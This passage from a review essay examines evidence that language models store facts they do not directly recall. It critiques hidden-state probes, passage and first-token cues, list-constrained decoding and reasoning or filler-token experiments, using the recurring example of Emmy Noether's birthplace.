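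One could test this with a control that adds a wrong answer the model never sampled to each question's candidates, such as the spouse of someone else from the same period and country, and counts how often the probe ranks it first. The 9% would be strong evidence of stored facts if that happened for 1% of questions, but very weak evidence if it happened for 8%. *Inside-Out* does not include this control. Its appendix only compares the scores with and without the reference answer.

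The published numbers give some reason to suspect that the probe favors answers added by hand. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have raised accuracy by 23.1 points over greedy decoding. Choosing with the probe raised it by 2.5 points, or 11% of that possible gain. When the samples contained no correct answer, the probe ranked the added reference answer first for about 16% of questions. We would expect the reverse, or at least no difference, because a model should know the answers it sometimes produces at least as well as the ones it never produces. The comparison is rough, because the probe may also have replaced some correct greedy answers with wrong ones, in which case it picked out more correct answers than its net gain implies.

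The comparison may also have been unfair to the external methods. Every wrong candidate was an answer the model had sampled at least once, so a reference answer missing from the samples was bound to rank near the bottom by plain probability. P(True) does not have this problem, and the 40% gap is measured against the best external method. But the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. They did not try a score that corrects for how probable an answer is in general, which might have ranked "BMW" lower. Liu and colleagues' explanation, that probes are better calibrated, doesn't apply here because K depends only on the order of the answers to each question.

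Even with a fair control, the probe might still rank many reference answers first because the candidate answer can act as a cue. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and the candidate. The candidate can therefore help in the same way as the list of options helped models that could choose an invented celebrity's name but not produce it. In such a case, the model has stored the fact and the probe correctly ranks the answer first, but the question alone gives that answer no more probability than a random name, so sampling more answers would not bring it out.

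### Whether the signal is about the model's own knowledge

Several later studies test whether a model's hidden states contain information that an outside observer could not work out. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. They compared a probe on the model's own hidden states with probes on the hidden states of other models reading the same question. For two of the three main models, the probe on the model's own states had no advantage on factual questions. The probes seemed to detect how hard a question was, which any competent model's states reflect.

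The models also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this overlap was hiding a difference, so they tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, probes of the model's own states did better than outside probes for all three models and all three sets of factual questions. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and perfect prediction, and there was none for mathematics. The advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and became reliable from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model, as one might expect if the signal comes from the model retrieving a fact from memory.

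This is careful evidence that hidden states carry a little information about whether retrieval has worked, but it does not show what the model retrieved. The probe is given no candidate answers, so it could predict that a model will fail on Noether's birthplace without containing any trace of "Erlangen". Ashuach and colleagues also mention a finding by Chi and colleagues (2025) that when a model errs by retrieving an incorrect association, its internal states look the same as when it answers correctly. This makes such errors hard to detect from those states. "Göttingen" would be such an error, since the model has a real and strong link between Noether and that town.

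Comparisons that include candidate answers raise a different problem, because another model may have learned the correct answers too. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers to exam questions were right, apparently because Qwen had learned more of the answers. This is evidence against the idea that a model has special access to its own correctness, but not against the idea that it stores facts, because two models can both have learned where Noether was born. If a probe on another model's hidden states ranked "Erlangen" first, that would be evidence only about the other model.

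Other recent work measures how much hidden states add to simpler information, and they mostly add little. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that in small models, hidden states improve predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less over features of the question, which is within the noise, and make predictions slightly worse for obscure items. The paper's explanation is that hidden states must encode a refusal because refusing is something the model does, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) finds real but modest improvements over information from the outputs. AUC rose by 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on multiple-choice questions, and by 0.004 or less on a second task, where the simpler information was already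 nearly perfect.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) gives more support for hidden knowledge. It finds that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimates economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers do, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the linear model can estimate a region's unemployment rate closely even if the language model never stored that rate, provided the hidden states reflect that the region is rural or in a poor country. Names are a harder test, because a name like "Erlangen" can't be approximated by averaging other towns.

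### A reversed conclusion

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest claims for probing in this group of studies, though it has since changed its conclusion. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, picking the answer with the highest score beat picking the most probable one by 10 to 32 points on school science questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The paper originally concluded that a model's internal representation contains more information about correctness than the model uses in its answers.

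The paper's listing now has a new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and a new abstract covering 12 models and 36 model-benchmark combinations. This appears to be the current version, so the earlier gains are not a reliable guide to Armstrong and colleagues' present view.

Some results in the earlier version already pointed toward the new title. The large gains on TruthfulQA required a direction calculated from TruthfulQA questions. The direction calculated from science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA in the three smaller models, and on a test of completing everyday sentences it scored 11 to 27 points lower than choosing the most probable answer. Armstrong and colleagues described the TruthfulQA direction as separating well-calibrated answers from overconfident ones. Such a direction could score well by favouring cautious wording, whether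 or not the model held the relevant facts.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested their method once on answers that the model produced itself. For each TriviaQA question, the model gave five answers, one greedy and four sampled, and the method picked the one with the highest score. Accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%, although a perfect choice among the same five answers would have reached 46.7%. They attributed the drop to a mismatch in format, because they had calculated the direction from short answers and applied it to full sentences. That is plausible, since Orgad and colleagues did better on TriviaQA with a probe that was trained on the same kind of question and read the answer's own tokens. But in *Inside-Out*, both the candidate answers and the probe's training examples were short, and the probe still recovered only about a tenth of the gain available from correct answers that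 the model had already sampled.

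## Evidence from richer contexts and partial cues

Researchers can also look for a stored fact without access to hidden states, by changing the text before the answer. Suppose a model usually says that Noether was born in Göttingen, but names Erlangen when it has to continue the opening lines of her biography. It may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it when asked directly. But the extra text can also help a model that never stored the fact, by narrowing down the possible answers or even revealing the right one.

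### Completing the original passage

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test models in this way in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts they built from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The researchers test whether a model has stored this fact by giving it the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and letting it continue. In a second version, a direct question replaces the unfinished sentence. The passages average 116 words. The researchers test whether the model knows the fact by asking four questions without the passage: two wordings of a direct question, whose answer is Paterson, and two of a reverse question, whose answer is the band.

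The model answers each of these six items eight times at a temperature of 1, and a grader marks the answers. The score for an item *q* is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out partly correct and unclear answers. A fact counts as stored ("encoded", in their wording) if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two items with the passage. It counts as known if g is above 0.5 on all four questions. The models answer the four questions both with and without thinking, which means writing out intermediate text before the answer. They never use thinking on the items with the passage, because it might let them work out an answer they had not stored.

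The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not considered |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

For every model, a few facts (under 0.5%) passed all four questions without thinking but failed both items with the passage. Calderon and colleagues put these down to noise and left them out. The other results, as percentages of all facts, were these:

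| Model | Stored | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
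| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

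By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. But Gemini 3 Pro had stored and did not directly recall 26% of all the facts, and for GPT-5 the figure was 34%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for strong models is now recalling facts rather than storing them.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs only one pass out of two to count as stored but four out of four to count as known. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each item, with or without the passage. It would "store" 99% of the facts but "know" only 66%. In reality, a model that passes one item about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the definitions account for less of the gap than this example suggests.

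The reverse questions also widen the gap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and both reverse questions for 74%. It therefore failed at least one direct question for about 17% of its stored facts. This figure is a better guide to the Noether case, because someone who wants to know where she was born doesn't need the model to name a mathematician born in Erlangen.

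### Rare facts, reverse questions and recognition

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rarer facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a 5-point gap. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rarer ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a 21-point gap. In 10 of the 13 models, the gap in recall was much larger than the gap in storage. These results suggest that models have often learned the obscure facts they get wrong, although researchers had often attributed such errors to the model never having learned the facts. However, a gap in storage is hard to detect when a model passes nearly every item with a passage. If the passages made the answers easy to infer, they would help with rare and popular facts alike and hide a real difference in what the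 model had stored.

All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, which fits the reversal curse in the experiments with invented celebrities. When the models could choose from four options, nine did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and merely fail to produce the answer.

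Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain this, because a model choosing at random among four options would get more than half of eight answers right just 3% of the time. Elimination might explain some of it. One question asks for the bassist who joined three former members of Friends Again in Love and Money, and the options include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who had both been in Friends Again. A model that knows who was in Friends Again can rule out both without linking Paterson to Love and Money.

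Rewording the questions did not significantly change the overall success rate in any of 104 comparisons. A model may still recall a particular fact under one wording and not another, as long as such differences cancel out across facts.

### Inferring the answer from the passage

A passage of about 100 words can contain many hints. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reject facts that a reader could guess from the passage. Its three rounds of checks, which also looked for ambiguous passages, removed 64% of the candidates. But some examples in their instructions to the model suggest that the standard was lenient. One passage that they present as suitable describes a novelist who had won a National Book Award, and stops just before naming the 2003 prize for which another of the novelist's books was a finalist. Many readers could supply the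 answer, the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction, without having heard of the book. Another example, from the instructions for writing questions, says that a tackle in American football is most closely associated with a player called Roy Williams, then asks what the press calls the rule against it, which is "The Roy Williams Rule".

These examples come from a small set of articles that Calderon and colleagues excluded from the final test, so they do not show how many of the 2,150 passages have the same problem. As a rough guide, Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, passed for 14% of the facts, so hints plain enough for a very weak model can account for at most that share. GPT-5 can draw much subtler inferences, so hints could account for a larger share of the facts it passed.

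A better check would use facts that the model cannot have stored. For example, WikiProfile includes a question about where a fossil's owner lent it in December 2024, and a model whose training data ended before then could complete that passage only by inference. The pass rate on such facts, which Calderon and colleagues do not report, would estimate how often a model can infer the answer from the passage.

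Inference from the passage is a smaller worry for most of the facts than for the recall failures. Gemini 3 Pro answered all four questions correctly without any passage for 72% of the facts, and for another 15% when it could think. Few people would doubt that it had stored most of these. For the remaining 11% that count as stored, the passage is the main evidence of storage, so these facts are the most likely to be misclassified if the passages let the model infer the answers.

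### Thinking, and the majority threshold

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. For facts that were not stored, it succeeded in only 5–20% of cases. (The paper also gives the upper figure as 15%, but GPT-5-mini's results work out to 19%.) Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

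This is some evidence that passing with the passage reflects something real about the fact, since it predicts what the model can do later without the passage. But a stored fact may already pass three of the four questions, while a fact that fails even with the passage is probably far from passing any. Thinking would then let more of the stored facts pass even if it helped equally with every question. The second group is also small for the best models, with only about 40 facts for Gemini 3 Pro.

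In most of the models trained to think, thinking increased both the share of questions answered correctly at least once in eight tries and the share answered correctly nearly every time. In the larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step, the first share rose but the second fell. The extra correct answers from those models are therefore less reliable, and some may be correct by chance because the answers varied more.

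Eight samples reveal very little about a fact that the model produces once in 128 tries. All eight would be wrong 94% of the time, and the chance of getting the five correct answers needed to pass is about 1 in 600 million. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that eight samples are insensitive to probabilities below about 10%. A fact with a 40% chance of a correct answer would also fail a question 83% of the time. "Recall failure" therefore covers both facts that the model states 40% of the time and facts it would not state in a million tries, and WikiProfile cannot show how many of them are in the low-probability tail.

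The threshold is more informative about the passage's effect. If "Erlangen" has a probability of 1/128 after the bare question, a passage must improve its odds at least 127-fold to bring it to an even chance. Calderon and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to be correct, and the strongest models still passed for nearly all the facts. So the passages usually raise the right answer well past an even chance in these models. We would expect such a large effect if the model had seen the passage in training, but also if the passage made the answer obvious.

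Failing with the passage also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. If the passage raised the probability of "Erlangen" from 1/128 to 30%, the model would almost certainly have learned or inferred something relevant, but it would pass only about 6% of the time.

### Supplying the first token

First-Token Cueing gives the model much less help. Sok and colleagues begin the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and generate the rest with greedy decoding. For the question about Noether, the model would have to continue from "Er". They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. They excluded single-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer.

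The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, depending on the model. The share was over 40% for every model except the three weakest, and it changed little with size among the stronger models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cue corrected 46% of 4,628 errors but also made 5.5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

How well the cue worked depended on where the right first token had ranked among the model's own choices. These are averages over the 16 models:

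| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Errors the cue corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

In the first row, the model had already begun with the right token, so the cue changed nothing, and the 5.5% presumably reflects small differences between runs or in grading. The last two rows matter more for rare answers and account for about a third of all corrected errors, going by these averages. A token that ranks below 1,000th has a probability below 1 in 1,000, so 128 samples would include an answer that starts with it less than 12% of the time, and usually far less. If these corrections reveal stored facts, many stored facts are unlikely to appear in 128 samples because their first tokens rank too low.

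### When "P" gives away "Paris"

A partial cue can raise accuracy even when the model doesn't know the fact, because the cue contains part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it. Similarly, suppose a model asked for Noether's birthplace guesses evenly among 200 German towns, and only Erlangen and Erfurt begin with "Er". It names Erlangen 0.5% of the time without the cue, but half the time when its answer has to start with "Er".

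Some of the results suggest this happens. Longer first tokens, which reveal more of the answer, produced larger gains. In Russian the first token is often a single letter, and the cue raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by only 9 points, compared with 20 points on English versions of the questions. The model's accuracy without the cue was fairly similar in the two languages (44% and 52%).

Sok and colleagues checked that the content of the cue matters. Starting the response with a random token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and a plausible but wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models. These checks rule out the possibility that any change to the start of the response would help, but not guessing, since a model that guesses would also do better with a true hint than with a false one.

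Their crossed-cue control answers the objection better. They took questions where the right first token was outside the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the model's probability. They then paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a place or a person, and swapped the cues. If they paired the question about Noether with one whose answer was Leipzig, for example, the model would answer each question once starting with "Er" and once starting with "Le". They measured how confidently the model continued by averaging the entropy of its token probabilities, which is low when one continuation dominates.

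The swap controls for tokens that have predictable continuations whatever the question, such as "Leon", which nearly always becomes "Leonardo". Every token serves once as the right start and once as the wrong one, so such effects cancel out. The main comparison also uses only questions for which the model had originally given the two starts similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7.

The models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 66.7% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 65.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, 64.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 60.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Each figure comes from more than a thousand questions, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the cue merely supplied information, the models should have continued both starts with equal confidence.

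The effect is modest, however. If a model always favoured the right start when it had stored the fact and otherwise favoured either start equally often, these figures would imply that it had stored the fact for 20% to 33% of the questions. Even that may be too high, because two starts with equal probabilities can lead to names that are not equally plausible. "Er" leads to a German university town, while the other cue might lead to a river or a country. Sok and colleagues partly addressed this by matching Llama 3.1 8B's questions on finer types, such as city or country. The right cues then had the higher total confidence in 69% of pairs, down from 72% with the broad types. A stricter control would compare "Erlangen" with "Tübingen" or another town equally plausible for a German mathematician.

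Sok and colleagues also tested whether the model could fix its errors by reasoning, giving it 16 attempts at each question to write out its reasoning and then answer. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. They treat one success in 16 as a sign that the model has stored the fact, and credit this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But WikiProfile tests storage without any thinking, and counts a fact as recalled with thinking only if most answers to all four questions are right. One success in 16 is much easier to achieve by luck. The overlap could also arise because some questions have only a handful of plausible answers, which makes them easier to guess both with a first token and with 16 attempts.

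### Why the right start still loses

Sok and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B's confidence could be used to pick out the right start of an answer. For each letter from A to Z and each digit, they took the most probable token beginning with that character and let the model complete the answer, which gave 36 candidates per question. At least one candidate was correct for 64.2% of questions, compared with 50.0% for greedy decoding. Picking the candidate with the highest total probability raised accuracy only to 52.2%, and picking the one whose continuation was most confident lowered it to 45.7%.

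The questions where greedy decoding had started with the wrong character show why. In 83% of them, the model continued the right character more confidently than most of the other 35, but in only 40% did it continue the right character more confidently than its own first choice. In the example, a model may prefer "Erlangen" to "Augsburg" and "Leipzig", which suggests it knows something about Noether, and still prefer "Göttingen" to all of them. Trying more starts does not help, because "Göttingen" is always one of the candidates. The crossed-cue control found a preference for the right start partly because it left the model's first choice out of the comparison.

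### One answer under several names

Even when Sok and colleagues began Llama 3.1 70B's response with the entire reference answer, the largest possible cue, the grader rejected the response for 19% of the errors. One reason is that a model may keep writing and turn the answer into something else, as when "Colorado" becomes "Colorado River". Another is that graders reject acceptable answers. One of the researchers checked 200 responses and found 14 grading mistakes, of which 13 were rejections of correct responses, including "1776" where the reference answer was 4 July 1776.

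A related problem arises before grading, because a model can split its probability among several names for the same thing. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" (for another accepted name) 0.131. Together with some less probable variants, these first tokens total 0.501. But the most probable single token is "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.312, so greedy decoding gets the question wrong.

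About half of this model's samples would begin with one of the accepted names, so it would do well on a count of 128 samples if the grader accepted all of those names. Splitting the probability among several names lowers the count only if the grader rejects some of them. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 1/128, divided evenly among four names, and the grader recognises only one. The expected number of correct answers in 128 samples then falls from 1 to 0.25, and the chance of seeing none rises from 37% to 78%.

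Yeom and colleagues measured how common such cases are by adding up the probability of every token that could begin an accepted name. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. The total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, and this share rose with model size within each family. They conclude that larger models often answer incorrectly even though the right answer is available to them.

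Most of these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. In about 80% of them, greedy decoding chose a token that could begin the right answer, then continued with a wrong one. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model outputs "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" is little evidence of whether the model had Smith in its parameters. For Llama 3.1 70B, 780 of 1,659 wrong answers met the 0.2 threshold. In only 170 of those, or 10% of all wrong answers, did greedy decoding start with a token that fits none of the accepted names. Some of the remaining cases may not be errors, because Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless it contained one of the listed names word for word.

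They also argue that splitting helps explain why the model answers wrongly. In Qwen 3.5 9B, they compared errors that began with a wrong token to correct answers that also met the 0.2 threshold. The best single token for the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the correct answers. But this difference is largely built into the comparison. When greedy decoding starts with a wrong token, that token is at least as probable as the best right one, so the right one's probability cannot exceed 0.5. A fairer comparison would match the correct answers to the errors on total probability, rather than only requiring a total above 0.2.

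Splitting seems to matter mainly in smaller models and in models without instruction training. Yeom and colleagues find that larger instruction-trained models put most of the right answer's probability on one name, and that they err because a wrong answer has an even higher probability. The average probability of the top-ranked wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. This resembles the case where "Göttingen" is more probable than "Erlangen", and combining different names for Erlangen would not change the result.

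### Restricting the answer to a list

One way to deal with different names is to allow only one name for each thing. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) list every answer a database gives for the relevant type of question, such as all the manufacturers it lists. As the model writes its answer, they block any token that would not continue a name on the list. The model's parameters do not change.

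El Hamdani and colleagues tested this on 19,137 questions, many of which have several correct answers. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it gives. Llama 3.1 70B scored 32.3% when it answered freely and 46.0% with the list. The 8B version went from 20.8% to 33.0%, slightly above the larger model's score without the list. They conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what models know.

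Some of the improvement comes from the list removing an artificial penalty. Free answers had to match the correct answer exactly, so a model that wrote a full sentence containing the right name scored nothing. But the list can also change the answer itself. When asked for the language of the Indian television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the model produced "Punjabi" as a free answer but "Hindi", which is correct, when it had to choose from the list.

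In a further experiment, El Hamdani and colleagues partly separated these effects by replacing the short lists with a single list of 3.6 million names for all questions. This list still fixed the form of the answer but ruled out far fewer wrong answers. The 70B model then scored 35.8%, keeping only about a quarter of its improvement, while the 8B model scored 29.1% and kept about two-thirds. Most of the larger model's gain therefore depended on having a shortlist for the type of question.

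A shortlist does not identify the right answer, so a model that does well with one may be using real knowledge. But having few options also makes guessing much easier. For instance, the 70B model's score on singers' voice types rose from zero to 45.3% with a shortlist. The model probably scored zero more because of the form of its answers than because of ignorance. However, there are only a few common voice types, and a model could get a good part of the new score by picking "soprano" for women and "tenor" for men.

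## Evidence from reasoning before the answer

A model can also supply its own cues by thinking before it answers. The text it writes, called a reasoning trace, plainly helps with arithmetic, where each line builds on the one before. Noether's birthplace needs no such working out, so it is less obvious why a trace should help. But the trace does change the probability of the answer *a*, which now depends on whatever trace *c* the model happens to write:

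P(a | q) = sum over all traces c of P(c | q) × P(a | q, c)

Suppose a model gives "Erlangen" a probability of 1/128 when it answers directly where Emmy Noether was born. When it reasons first, one trace in 20 includes the fact that her father, the mathematician Max Noether, was a professor at Erlangen, and after such a trace the model answers "Erlangen" 90% of the time. If the other traces leave the probability at 1/128, the total probability is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95/128, or about 5.2%, and the expected number of correct answers in 128 samples rises from 1 to about 7. This could happen whether or not the model has stored her birthplace, since many children are born where their fathers work.

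### The same models with reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Comparing the two modes within the same model holds its parameters, and therefore its stored facts, constant. The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a test of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 on the same four topics as *Inside-Out*: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

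Pass@k was higher with reasoning for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled pass@k, as with Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. To summarise a whole curve, they averaged the relative improvement over all values of *k*, giving each a weight of *k*:

Ω = Σ k × (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / (pass@k without) ÷ Σ k

When *k* runs from 1 to 100, values above 50 carry three-quarters of the weight, so Ω mostly measures whether a large pool of answers contains a right one. Ω was highest for the models that did worst without reasoning.

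Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning unlocks correct answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. That is a strong claim to base on 100 samples, which would miss an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 90% of the time. We should also expect the gap between results with and without reasoning to widen with more samples whenever reasoning raises small probabilities, for whatever reason. If it raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer rises by 0.9 percentage points with one sample and 54 with 100.

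The sampling settings may also have excluded some answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 in both modes, which can exclude a rare direct answer completely. With reasoning, the cut-off applies anew after each trace, so a trace that made "Erlangen" more likely could bring it back. Qwen3-32B ran with its developer's recommended settings, which put top-p at 0.95 with reasoning but only 0.8 without. Part of its large improvement may therefore come from cutting off less of the tail. Sampling both modes at *T* = 1 without truncation would rule out this explanation.

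Splitting hard questions into steps does not seem to explain why reasoning helps on SimpleQA Verified. Ninety percent of its questions need only one step, and reasoning did not help more on those labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, though there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

### Extra computation

A trace gives the model more computation as well as more text, because the model computes hidden states for every extra token and can use them when it produces its answer. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy with a single sample rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set.

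The extra tokens themselves seem to help. In reasoning mode, the model did consistently worse when the phrase was written only once than when it was repeated. Keeping the mode the same controls for the possibility that the model performs better in reasoning mode because it had more training in it.

With its real traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions (975 and 961 of each 1,000). Meaningless filler thus produced most of the improvement in single-answer accuracy. Filler did less well on Ω, where no length of it matched real reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,384.

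A good reason for filler to fall short is that its words are fixed in advance, so a result from the last layer at one token cannot feed into the first layer at the next. Real reasoning allows this because the model writes a word and then reads it back.

Earlier models needed special training to benefit from filler tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) taught models to use rows of dots to solve two algorithmic tasks, and found this hard to teach. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports gains in mathematics for newer models without such training.

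The filler result is some of the best evidence that direct answers understate what a model has stored, because the filler, "Let me think.", contains no information about the question. The published example is less persuasive. Asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and the correct 2018 with filler. A model unsure between the two years could give those answers by chance. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because random variation would not raise the accuracy of single answers across 1,000 questions.

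### Related facts as cues

In the real traces, the model made few deductions. It listed candidate answers, planned searches that it could not run, and recalled facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that these facts make the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming.

To test this, the researchers used a language model to extract the facts from each trace and remove any that just repeated the question. They then filtered out every statement that linked the question to either the correct answer or the answer the model had given, with a separate pass for each. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts, either as context with reasoning off or in place of its trace with reasoning on. For comparison, they repeated both tests with filler of similar length.

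The facts did considerably better than the filler in both modes and recovered most of the pass@k improvement from reasoning. On the questions about spouses, manufacturers, labels and authors, the short list did as well as the full trace it replaced.

The filter left in facts that mentioned the right answer without identifying it as the answer, so the model could have copied it from them. A stricter filter removed every fact containing the answer. Performance fell but stayed well above its level with filler, so copying cannot explain the whole effect.

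Some facts may still be clues that the model wrote after it had found the answer. If a trace names a novelist and then describes the prize the novelist won, the prize can point to the novelist even after the filter has removed the name. The experiment therefore shows that the facts help the model produce the answer, but not that they led the model to it in the original trace.

In one example, a model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt included the other nine kings, but with filler instead, it named the seventh king. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a summary of the research, describes the first nine kings as a warm-up for recalling the tenth. But the question requires counting, and a model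 could know the order of succession without having stored that Birendra was the tenth king. In that case, it would have worked out the answer from facts it recalled.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained one model to write connecting facts for a separate, unchanged model. This setup makes the effect of those facts easier to isolate, but the prompts also included retrieved facts, so they were not closed-book.

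### Invented facts and longer traces

A model that writes its own cues may write false ones. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in all the traces with a language model that could search the web, then compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that had at least one error:

| Questions | Correct answers, all facts correct | Correct answers, at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
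| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| Spouses, manufacturers, labels, authors | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could come from the questions, since a model is likely to invent more facts and answer less accurately when the question is about an obscure person. The checker had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, which would make obscure topics look even worse.

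The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of trace within each question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate of the traces with false facts against that of the clean traces. A slope of 1 would mean no difference. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which they interpret as a real gap.

But noise in the clean rates would also flatten the line. If false facts made no difference, the true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every question had just ten clean traces, a fitted line with a free intercept would have a slope of about 0.83 instead of 1. Many questions had more than ten clean traces, which reduces the problem, but the average difference within questions would be better evidence than the slope.

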